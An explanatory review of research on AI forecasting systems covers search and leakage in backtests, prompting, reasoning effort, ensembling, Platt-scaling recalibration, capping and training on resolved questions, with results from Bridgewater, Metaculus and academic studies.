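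Alur and colleagues conclude that access to prices strongly reduces the effect of search, but in their own figures the improvement from search falls only slightly, from 0.031 without the price to 0.028 with it. A price in the prompt therefore cannot be the whole reason why earlier researchers saw no benefit. It is more likely that the two causes combined, because a few one-shot queries mostly return news that traders have already taken into account, while a thorough search finds more. The experiment did not include one-shot search, so it does not test this directly. It also used only o3, so it does not show whether the weaker models of 2024 would have benefited from better search. With only 76 questions, the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

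### Did the searches find the answers?

All of these results come from backtests, where leakage of later information would favour every version with search over the version without. Bridgewater's agents asked for information from before a given date, but the providers sometimes returned newer material. When asked for the share price of the fashion company Tapestry as of July 2024, provider A gave the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a financial website. When asked about a chess player's rating, it used the current Wikipedia article and mentioned a tournament from the following January.

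Alur and colleagues had a language model judge the search results for signs of later knowledge, then checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. The judge had flagged 81 of these results, of which 16 were real leaks, and had missed 9 leaks among the other 421. In the full collection of 4,411 results, it flagged 236, of which about 47 should be real leaks at the same rate. Since the judge caught 16 of the 25 leaks in the sample, the researchers estimated that it missed about 26 more in the full collection. This gives a leakage rate of (47 + 26) / 4,411, or about 1.65%.

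This estimate is probably too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of the full collection, so the sample seems to have overrepresented them, which makes the judge look better at catching leaks than it was. If the judge missed leaks at the rate found among the sample's unflagged results (9 in 421), it missed about 89 in the full collection, and the leakage rate is closer to 3%.

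Even so, leaks do not seem to explain the benefit of search. Removing everything the judge flagged raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and forecasting 50% on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. Neither check accounts for leaks the judge missed, but both changes are small next to the 0.0090 improvement from search.

Leakage may be worse with other models. When the team ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same pipeline on the harder set, it scored better than the market price. The team then found that 17% of its news queries had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. The same tools can evidently leak at very different rates depending on the queries a model writes, so a leakage audit of one model doesn't show how much leakage another will have.

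### The live test

Alur and colleagues also ran a live test, which rules out leakage. For a week in August 2025, they drew 250 open prediction markets at random each night and ran their system on them with and without search. Neither version had access to market prices. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed.

| | With search | Without search | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 closed markets, Brier score | 0.1002 | 0.3609 | 0.1111 |
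| Open markets, squared distance from the price | 0.0522 | 0.0910 | – |

Without search, the system did much worse than someone who always answers 50%. Its score was about what a forecaster would get by always giving only a 40% chance to whatever actually happened. The system had evidently drawn confident conclusions from outdated information. With search, it scored slightly better than the market on 64 questions, but that is far too few to show that it was the better forecaster.

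The benefit of search here was 0.26, nearly thirty times as large as in the backtest. One reason is that the model's knowledge was older. Alur and colleagues give o3's cutoff as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another, so its knowledge was between two and nine months old for the ForecastBench questions, which date from July 2024, and at least fourteen months old by August 2025. Another reason is the choice of markets. A market that closes within days often depends on something that has just happened, while many ForecastBench questions come from databases where past patterns are a good guide. For a typical question, the benefit probably lies between the two results.

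On markets that were still open, search moved the system's forecasts closer to the market prices, which the system could not see. This suggests that the system was finding much of the same information as the traders, though closeness to a price is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

The live test compared agentic search with no search at all, so it cannot show whether agentic search is better than one-shot search, though Metaculus cites the result as support for that claim.

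### Does the search provider matter?

Metaculus has tested search providers on live questions by running bots with the same model and prompt but different sources of news. In tests that Wilson and Bash reported in 2025, AskNews looked better than Exa and Perplexity, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped. In May 2026 Metaculus published *Does Your Bot's Search Provider Matter?*, which covers three seasons of 2025. No provider had a statistically significant advantage, and the top provider changed from season to season.

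The spring 2026 tournament gave a similar result. Eleven bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search arrangements. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 peer points per question (interval −2.04 to 8.99), and the one using AskNews averaged 3.23 (interval −0.29 to 6.76). The AskNews bot clearly beat only three of the others, two using Exa and one using Google. It also scored higher than a bot that did no research, but their intervals overlapped.

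That last result is hard to reconcile with Bridgewater's live test, in which the system without search did terribly. The prompt may be part of the explanation. Metaculus gives its bots a paragraph of background on each question, the detailed resolution criteria, today's date and a statement that the criteria have not yet been met, so even a bot that never searches receives some current information. Checking whether intervals overlap can also miss real differences between bots that answered the same questions, and a question-by-question comparison might have revealed one.

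Using several providers looked more promising than choosing the right one. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covered 39 developers, 29 of them prize winners, after the autumn 2025 tournament. The prize winners used an average of 1.75 research sources, compared with 1.00 for the others. The number of sources correlated moderately with the total score (0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

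The correlation was weaker in the next survey, Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, which covers spring 2026. It was 0.19 across 42 bots, and chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.23). The two surveys' figures are not quite comparable, because the autumn one uses total scores, which favor bots that answer more questions, and the spring one uses averages. Among individual methods, reading web pages directly correlated most strongly with good scores (0.33), followed by OpenAI's web search (0.27). The correlation for AskNews was close to zero, and those for Exa and Perplexity were slightly negative. None of these correlations was significant after a correction for the 33 features tested. Developers who spent more hours on their bots also tended to score better, so the link between sources and scores may partly reflect how careful the developers were.

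A second search may still help, whichever company provides it, by finding information the first one missed. *Better AI Fact Finding Through Model Choice* found that independent searches turned up a lot of different information even when they started from the same prompt.

### Missing facts and the skill of finding them

Search gives a model facts it lacked and a chance to look for them well, but only the ability to look well is a forecasting skill. After fourteen months without news, a superforecaster would do badly on questions about the coming week. A day with the newspapers would improve their forecasts enormously without making them a better forecaster. Most of the difference in Bridgewater's live test probably comes from access to missing facts in this way, so it shows how much an uninformed model is missing, not how good its judgment is.

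Searching well requires knowing what to look for. Anyone who searched on the Grok question would have found Musk's announcement, but a forecaster needs some understanding of why such forecasts go wrong to think of checking whether xAI usually meets its announced dates. Bridgewater's supervisor does something similar when it looks up a base rate that its agents give different estimates of.

Comparing one-shot and agentic search gives a rough idea of how much this skill helps. With provider A, one-shot search improved the Brier score by 0.0056, and letting the model choose its own follow-up queries improved it by another 0.0034. These figures don't fully separate search skill from access to news, because the model also writes the queries in one-shot search and the best version had the extra news collection. But they suggest that a good part of the benefit comes from giving the model recent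 news, which a developer can do for any model without changing its weights.

Models also differ in how well they search. In the fact-finding experiments, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally did best, especially with agentic search. All three are general-purpose models, so a model can have some skill at finding relevant facts without special training in forecasting. However, the experiments evaluated the facts the models found and did not measure how much those facts improved forecast accuracy.

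## Do better prompts and longer reasoning help?

Once a model has the relevant facts, it must turn them into a probability. Developers can try to improve this step by telling the model how to forecast, for instance by starting from a base rate. They can also let it reason for longer, or choose a model trained to reason at length before answering. A third method is to require structured output, where the model has to write down intermediate results, such as a running probability or a weight for each piece of evidence. Many systems combine these methods, but in experiments that test them separately, instructions have rarely produced a measurable gain. Longer reasoning and structured output have produced gains, though not for every model.

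### Telling a model how to forecast

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a control prompt that only asked for a probability. Some of the 37 added advice from research on human forecasters, others used techniques from work on language models, and a few offered incentives such as a tip. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) answered 100 ForecastBench questions without search. A second study combined the more promising prompts, added some from other researchers, and included OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini.

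| Instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Imagine 100 similar cases and count how often the event occurs | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| List reasons for and against | −0.009 |
| All the promising advice from human forecasting (second study) | −0.009 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Offer of a tip | +0.006 |
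| Work through conditional odds, in a prompt written by superforecasters (second study) | +0.023 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Only the last three effects were statistically significant, and all three made the forecasts worse. A simpler analysis did find significant benefits from the two base-rate prompts, but it treated four models' answers to the same question as independent.

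The main analysis also seems to have corrected for multiple tests twice, which makes the helpful prompts look weaker than they were. The best prompt's result has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.01. Correcting once for 37 tests raises this to 0.128, but the published figure is 0.774. Even 0.128 isn't significant, but the study could easily have missed a real benefit of 0.01, about what search added in Bridgewater's backtest. A small gain from thinking about base rates is therefore plausible but unproven. Metaculus reports that among prize-winning bots in autumn 2025, those that calculated base rates rigorously also tended to score higher.

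The models in this test had little information to apply good advice to. For example, one question asked whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December, and the models had no weather forecast. Their average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, not much better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

Bad prompts can reduce accuracy by more than good prompts improve it. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, asked models to write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss an event on the day the question resolves. Earlier work had suggested that fiction might elicit knowledge that direct questions do not. With the same news articles, o3's Brier score worsened from 0.1352 with direct questions to 0.1985 with scripts, and most other models also did worse.

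### Letting a program find the prompt

People may be bad at guessing which instructions help. For Metaculus' *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting*, published in June 2025, Wilson used a program to search for better prompts. A model wrote 25 prompts, the program scored them on 112 questions, and the model then modified and combined the best five. This continued until the program had tried 100 prompts. Wilson then tested the best ones on 230 new questions.

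These questions were still open, so the program scored each forecast p against the Metaculus crowd's forecast c:

100 × [c(1 + log₂ p) + (1 − c)(1 + log₂(1 − p))].

This is the baseline score the forecaster would expect if the crowd's probability were exactly right. A forecaster who matched the crowd on every test question would have scored 38.8.

| Model | Usual Metaculus prompt | First optimised prompt | Second optimised prompt |
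|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

The weakest model gained a lot, GPT-4.1 gained somewhat, though the intervals overlapped, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gained nothing. The prompts written for GPT-4.1 also helped GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but they made DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 worse. A developer who tunes a prompt may therefore have to start again when a better model comes out.

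Metaculus then entered the optimised GPT-4.1 prompt in its autumn 2025 tournament. Over about 350 questions, the prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the usual prompt, according to Metaculus' summary of its second prompt study. One possible reason is that the training score was based on the crowd's forecast. Suppose the crowd is at 60% and a bot finds news that justifies 90%. The bot would score −42 for forecasting 90%, but +3 for repeating the crowd's 60%. Optimising this score can therefore favour prompts that lead bots to copy the crowd's mistakes, including forecasts that people have not updated. Metaculus also suggests that the training questions were unrepresentative, or that a prompt chosen on single forecasts did not suit bots that average several.

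The reversal may also be partly luck. In spring 2026, the averages of individual Metaculus bots typically had margins of error of three or four points, larger than the 1.95-point gap. A GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt averaged 6.84 that season and came seventh of Metaculus' 65 bots, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. The autumn result is good evidence that the first study's gain did not carry over reliably, but it does little to show that the optimised prompt was worse.

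### Longer reasoning

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at a standard and a higher setting, with the same prompt and questions. All eight did better at the higher setting. If extra reasoning made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, the probability of this result would be 0.004. However, they were not fully independent because they used the same questions.

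| Test | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, peer points (higher is better) | GPT-5.1: 4.56 | GPT-5.1 high: 11.32 |
| Metaculus, peer points | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 6.20 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 high: 8.94 |
| Metaculus, peer points | GPT-5.2: 6.47 | GPT-5.2 high: 8.62 |
| Lu, Brier score (lower is better) | o3: 0.1352 | o3-pro: 0.1386 |
| Lu, Brier score | DeepSeek V3: 0.1798 | DeepSeek R1: 0.1950 |
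| Schoenegger and colleagues, Brier score without search | GPT-4o: 0.208 | o1: 0.216 |

GPT-5.1 gained almost seven points, which moved it to first place among Metaculus' own bots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each gained between two and three points, which may be more typical.

In Lu's test, where all models received the same news summaries, more reasoning did not help. OpenAI built o3-pro to reason for longer than o3, but it scored slightly worse, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored worse than its ordinary model V3. Both differences could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 0.01. The DeepSeek models also differ in their training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

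Extra reasoning may bring diminishing returns. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 with an ordinary search agent on 90 questions, and the model did markedly worse at low effort than at medium or high. The comparison of o3 with o3-pro starts from a model that already reasons at length. Reasoning also can't replace missing facts. Without any news, o1 did no better than GPT-4o, which has the same knowledge cutoff.

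### A belief state that the model keeps updating

An agent that searches for a long time accumulates pages of results, and an important fact from an early search can get lost among them. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, has the agent maintain a short record containing its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions it still wants to answer. At each step, the model:

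1. reads the question, the latest record and the earlier search results;
2. writes an updated record and chooses an action, such as a search or opening a page;
3. receives the result and starts again, or submits a forecast, after at most ten steps.

One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent started at 50% and dropped to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised its forecast to 65% after finding President Trump's executive order and learning that Google Maps had changed its label. Several more searches were inconclusive, and the forecast stayed at 65%. The agent then considered that WorldAtlas uses static map images, which someone has to edit by hand, and submitted 28%. The site did not make the change in time. The other four runs did not consider the static maps, and the average of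 all five forecasts was 57%.

Murphy compared agents with and without the record in a backtest on 400 ForecastBench questions. Scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

| Model | Without the record | Change with the record | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.00 |

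For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this corresponds to the Brier score improving from about 0.097 to 0.084. Almost all of the improvement came from market questions, where the prompt included the market price. The model scored 78.9 on these questions without the record and 84.2 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 81.5, so about half of the gain only brought the model level with the price. The record also made separate runs agree more closely for both Gemini models but not for GPT-5.4, so it may mainly prevent erratic changes that GPT-5.4 was less prone to.

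### Why explicit Bayesian updating did worse

In this system, the model estimates how far each new fact should move the probability. Bayes' rule is a more principled method. It starts with the odds of an event, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. It then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the new evidence if the event were going to happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if not.

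Murphy tested this on 80 questions, using the same search results. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen (r₁) and if it were not (r₀). The update was

log odds after = log odds before + α × ln[(r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5)].

The factor α weakens each update because articles about the same announcement are not independent evidence. With α = 0.35 and ratings of 8 and 4, a forecast of 50% rises to about 56%.

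The best Bayesian version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.4 when the model updated the probability directly and 63.1 for the starting probabilities without any evidence. The Bayesian versions scored lower than direct updating even though Murphy chose the best α for each on the same questions. These values were all between 0 and 0.35, so using the model's ratings without scaling them down would have moved the forecasts too far.

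### From evidence to probability in AuditForecast

Cao and colleagues also multiply odds, but their system, AuditForecast, does more to control what goes into the calculation. It works in three stages:

1. The agent looks for a quantitative model that fits the question, searches for the inputs the model needs, and runs code to calculate a base probability p₀.
2. It looks for factors that this calculation leaves out. It drops any that the base probability already covers, and merges or drops those that share a cause.
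3. It gives each remaining factor a multiplier, above 1 if the factor favours Yes and below 1 if it favours No. A program then calculates the final odds:

o = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ, and p = o / (1 + o).

For a question about whether a share will close above a certain price, the agent might calculate p₀ = 30% from the share's past volatility. Multiplying the odds by invented factors of 1.5 for a ceasefire and 0.8 for weak results elsewhere in the industry raises them from 0.43 to 0.51, so the forecast becomes 34%.

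Cao and colleagues compared the system with a search agent using the same model, on live questions that resolved in April and May 2026. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model | Source of questions | Search agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1270 | 0.1494 |
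| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1074 | 0.1060 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1420 | 0.1617 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1284 | 0.1166 |

The improvement appears with all three models on both markets, including GPT-5.4, which gained nothing from Murphy's belief state. But many of the questions concern share or cryptocurrency prices, for which good formulas exist. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and the additional factors improved this only to 0.0938. On Polymarket's sports questions, GPT-5.4's score barely changed, from 0.2538 to 0.2517. On Kalshi's entertainment questions, the score improved from 0.1276 to 0.0943, which is more encouraging for judgmental forecasting.

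It is less clear which parts of the system matter. In a test on 37 events, the full version scored 0.0764. A version in which the model combined the factors in prose, without the formula, scored 0.0815, and versions without one of the two checks on the factors scored about 0.082. Confirming differences of 0.005 would take about 1,300 questions, even if the versions rarely disagreed by much.

### Is the advice useless or redundant?

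Instructions might have little effect because models can't carry them out, or because models already do what the instructions recommend. The second explanation is better for recent models given simple advice, such as considering base rates and arguing both sides. In the first Metaculus prompt study, new instructions helped the weakest model most and didn't help the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, even though its score of 20.3 was well below the maximum of 38.8. Metaculus' usual prompt already tells models to describe a scenario for each outcome and to give extra weight to the status quo. With this prompt, models forecast better when they reasoned for longer, so they had some ability that the instructions alone had not brought out. This evidence is indirect, since none of these studies measured how often models consider base rates without being told to.

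Bayesian updating is different because models seem to lack part of the skill it requires. They can follow the procedure, but they tend to overestimate how much a piece of evidence should change the forecast. The Bayesian prompt moved forecasts an average of 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control, and made them less accurate. Murphy's ratings worked best when α greatly weakened them. When Cao and colleagues had a model review GPT-5.4's multipliers after stock questions had resolved, it rated far more of them too strong than too weak.

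## What do averaging and recalibration add?

A model can give noticeably different probabilities across two runs on the same question. It generates text partly at random, and an agent that starts with a different search may miss an article that another run relied on. Most developers therefore average several forecasts, and many then recalibrate the average with a fixed formula. Both steps use only the finished probabilities, so developers can add them to any forecaster.

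### Why an average beats its typical member

Suppose three runs give 60%, 70% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.0867. The mean of the three forecasts is 73.3%, and it scores 0.0711. The difference of 0.0156 is exactly the variance of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. The same holds for any set of forecasts and for either outcome:

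Brier score of the mean forecast = mean Brier score − variance of the forecasts.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) credits this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994. Because a variance is never negative, the mean forecast cannot score worse than the individual forecasts do on average. It can score worse than the best individual forecast, as it does here, but nobody knows beforehand which forecast will be best.

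The identity also shows what makes a good ensemble, the usual name for a group of forecasts combined into one. The members should be accurate, because the first term is their average score, and they should err in different ways, because forecasts that are all wrong by the same amount have no variance to subtract. More disagreement does not always improve the ensemble. Adding a fourth run with a forecast of 10% raises the variance from 0.0156 to 0.0869, but it worsens the average score by more, so the mean forecast's score worsens from 0.0711 to 0.1806.

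### Ten runs of one model

In Bridgewater's backtest on ForecastBench, taking the mean of ten runs of the search agent improved the score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. The median scored 0.1138, and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts scored 0.1142, so the type of average hardly mattered. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain with GPT-5.1 and web search. On 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.1517 to 0.1417.

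The identity predicts how quickly this benefit runs out. If the runs are independent, averaging N of them improves the expected score by

(1 − 1/N) × V,

where V is the variance between runs on a typical question. Two runs bring half of the possible improvement, five bring 80% and ten bring 90%. Bridgewater's figures imply a V of about 0.0047, so even an unlimited number of runs would score about 0.1135. On the firm's harder set of market questions, Alur and colleagues saw the same pattern: a steep improvement up to five runs and a modest one from there to fifteen.

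The error that remains after averaging is common to all the runs. If every agent misreads the resolution criteria in the same way, adding more agents won't correct the mistake.

### Different models, different mistakes

Different models might share fewer mistakes. Schoenegger and colleagues tested this in their 2024 "silicon crowd" study. As *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) recounts, they took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions from a live tournament and could not distinguish its accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters. The result was striking for the models of the time, but 31 questions can reliably reveal only large differences, of around 0.05 in the Brier score if the two crowds typically disagree by ten percentage points. The study also did not establish why the combination worked.

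To find the reason, Aitchison and colleagues at Mantic gave four general models and a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b the same research on 113 Metaculus questions, so any disagreement came from how the models judged the evidence. They then scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The fine-tuned model also received about half the weight in the best three-model mixtures.

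The researchers measured each model's contribution by removing it and finding the best team without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 baseline points, though it was only the third most accurate model by itself. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. These figures are rough, since the researchers chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals.

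Diversity may also matter when models discuss a question. Xu and colleagues report that deliberation improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. Giving the members different evidence also helped keep them from simply following one another.

Adding more bots to a team can make its forecasts worse. In Metaculus' summer 2026 tournament, the ten best bots effectively tied with the professionals at −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, according to Wilson. At that score, the team typically gave about 62% to an outcome to which the professionals gave 70%. Teams of 30 or more bots also did worse than the top ten. A team's median forecast reflects its typical member, and the typical bot was much weaker than the best ones.

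### Can a model combine forecasts better than arithmetic?

Averaging leaves out the reasoning behind each forecast. A model given all ten explanations could detect that one run relied on an outdated article. Alur and colleagues tried three ways of using a model to review the explanations for the ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
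| A model reads all ten and writes a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
| A supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The model that had to pick a forecast chose one of the three most accurate in 29.7% of cases, about as often as a random choice would. The model that wrote its own forecast did slightly better, but the researchers found from its reasoning that it gave too much weight to outliers. It may have done so because an unusual forecast often comes with an unusual and interesting argument.

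The supervisor described earlier did best, probably because it finds new evidence and keeps the mean unless it is highly confident in its revision. Its 0.0015 gain is small and could just be variation between runs, since Alur and colleagues report both 0.1140 and 0.1159 for what appears to be the same system without supervisor or recalibration.

Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 reconcile forecasts on related questions instead. If a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, one of the numbers must be wrong, because the second event implies the first. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the 40% was correct, the change makes that forecast worse.

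When GPT-5.1 was given only the questions, the probabilities and the rules those probabilities had to satisfy, its revisions worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1577. When it was also given the reasoning behind each forecast, the score improved to 0.1428, although the two prompts also differed in other ways. A small model fine-tuned for this task reached 0.1375. None of these methods clearly beat the plain mean of ten runs, which scored 0.1417. Even the fine-tuned model's lead over the mean could be luck (p = 0.21). The fine-tuned model did make the forecasts much more consistent with one another, which matters to anyone using several of them together.

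### Stretching a forecast

Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the runs share, but a formula can if the bias is regular. Platt scaling corrects forecasts that are consistently too cautious or too bold. It converts a probability p into log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], and then calculates

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

Converting back gives the new probability. A slope a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a slope below 1 pulls them towards 50%. The offset b moves all forecasts towards Yes or No.

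With a slope of 1.73 and no offset, a forecast of 80% becomes about 92%. The odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and their natural logarithm is 1.39. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 2.40, which corresponds to odds of about 11 to 1.

| Original forecast | Slope 1.73 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% | 55% |
| 70% | 81% | 60% |
| 80% | 92% | 67% |
| 90% | 98% | 75% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 81% |

Forecasts below 50% move in the mirror image, so 20% becomes 8% with the steeper slope.

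Forecasting researchers call this kind of stretching extremising. One common version averages the log-odds of several forecasts and multiplies the result by a constant. Alur and colleagues show that this is the same as applying Platt scaling to a different kind of average. For the forecasts of 60%, 70% and 90%, averaging the log-odds gives 76%, while the ordinary mean is 73%. The choice of average made little difference in their test, where extremising the averaged log-odds scored 0.1085 and Platt scaling of the ordinary mean scored 0.1076.

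### Why are the forecasts too cautious?

Alur and colleagues suspect that models learn to hedge towards 50% from the late stage of training in which people rate their answers. They did not test this, but they give examples of hedging. One question asked whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. From how long the record had stood, the model o3 estimated the chance of someone breaking it at about 0.13% a week, or roughly 0.6% over the month. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97%, partly to allow for unknown risks. Some extra caution was reasonable, since the Paris Olympics fell within that month. Telling models to be less cautious did not work well, and the researchers found the formula more reliable than changing the prompt.

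Averaging can also make forecasts too cautious. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two agents each find a different, independent clue that justifies a forecast of 70%. Their average is 70%, but a forecaster who knew both clues would multiply the odds, (7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 5.4, and arrive at 84%. The average reflects the strength of a typical agent's evidence rather than all the evidence combined. If the agents have all read the same article, they have no separate evidence to combine, so there is no reason to move the average further from 50%.

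When Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' median forecasts, a slope of 1.72 scored best, so the superforecasters were also too cautious, even without training on human feedback. The best slope for Bridgewater's system was 2.27. Both slopes were chosen using the same questions they were scored on, so the scores somewhat overstate the benefit of scaling.

### How much recalibration gained

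Bridgewater used a slope of √3 (about 1.73), which Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed in theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts, so it did not have to fit one to its test questions. The Brier score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Recalibration alone accounts for 0.0049 of that drop if the final score also includes the supervisor's improvement to 0.1125, and for all 0.0064 if it does not. The report is unclear on this point. Either gain would be larger than the supervisor's 0.0015, and recalibration takes almost no computation.

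Most of the gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. The formula barely moves forecasts close to 50% and can improve those close to 0% or 100% only slightly. It also worsens any forecast on the wrong side of 50%.

Metaculus found a larger benefit for the bots in its first two tournaments of 2025. Platt scaling improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions (p < 0.001 for both). The improvement on yes-or-no questions is nearly twice what search added in Bridgewater's backtest, but it is an average over many bots, some of which were probably poorly calibrated to begin with.

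The benefit can be much larger for a badly calibrated model. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but improved those of three trained models by at most 0.007. Much of what training teaches may therefore be calibration.

### When the correction makes things worse

Changing a forecast from 80% to 92% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 86% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. A developer can learn how often they happen only from questions that have already resolved. Fitting a slope is therefore a form of training, with one or two adjustable numbers instead of billions, and like larger training runs it can fail when conditions change.

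Alur and colleagues fitted the Platt correction to Halawi and colleagues' older dataset and applied it to ForecastBench. The score improved only to 0.1104, a little over half as much as it did with the fixed slope. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that can fit any rising curve, barely improved the score when fitted to the older questions (0.1134). A flexible curve can more closely follow peculiarities of one set of questions that may not recur in the next.

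The fixed slope can also make forecasts worse. When Yuan and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the 2025 system, applied the same slope of 1.73 to GPT-5.1, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The newer model may hedge less. The researchers also seem to have stretched single runs, while the 2025 system stretched a combination of ten. Stretching a single run enlarges random errors that averaging would have reduced.

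Some models need the opposite correction. In *CHAIN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe overconfidence as widespread in model forecasts and say that its size varies with the subject and type of question. When they asked GPT-4o-mini for forecasts directly, its Brier score averaged 0.269 over four datasets, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Its forecasts were therefore further from 50% than its knowledge justified. A slope above 1 would generally make such forecasts worse, and one below 1 should help. The models they tested are older and weaker than the best forecasters of 2026, but a developer who uses a cheap model could have the same problem.

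The offset b can make forecasts worse when the share of questions that resolve Yes changes. If only a fifth of the old questions resolved Yes, the fitted formula may lower every forecast, which would hurt accuracy on a set where half resolve Yes. Murphy allows for such differences by fitting one slope for all of ForecastBench but a separate offset for each of its nine sources. He warns that his estimates of the benefit may be optimistic, because forecasts on the same question for other dates could remain in the data used to fit the formula.

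### Capping

Many developers also limit how extreme a forecast can be. Aitchison and colleagues keep every forecast between 5% and 95%. This guards against the occasional run in which the model misreads a question or treats an old article as news, and then gives the wrong answer a probability near 100%.

How much a cap helps depends on how often near-certain forecasts are wrong. Under Metaculus' baseline score, lowering a forecast from 99% to 95% reduces the score by about 6 points if the event happens and raises it by about 232 if it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than 2.5% of the events given 99% don't happen. Under the Brier score the threshold is similar, at 3%, but a single wrong forecast worsens the average far less.

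In Metaculus' autumn 2025 survey, 38% of the prize-winning developers capped their forecasts, and they tended to score higher than the other winners (a correlation of 0.48). The survey covered many practices and few developers, so the caps may not have caused the better scores. A cap also limits recalibration. A slope of 1.73 raises a 95% forecast to 99.4%, but a 95% cap lowers it back to 95%.

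## How is a model trained on questions whose answers are known?

Unlike recalibration, which only adjusts finished forecasts, fine-tuning can also change how a model interprets evidence. It requires questions whose answers are known to the trainers but absent from the model's earlier training data.

### The future to the model, the past to its trainers

Suppose a model's training data ends in June 2024. The data doesn't include the result of the US presidential election that November, but the model's trainers know who won. They can show the model news from October 2024, ask it to forecast the winner and score the forecast immediately.

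Trainers who don't use questions with known answers have to wait for events to happen. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes software that stores models' forecasts of live events and calculates the reward for each forecast once the event has resolved. This leaves almost no room for leakage, but feedback can take months to arrive.

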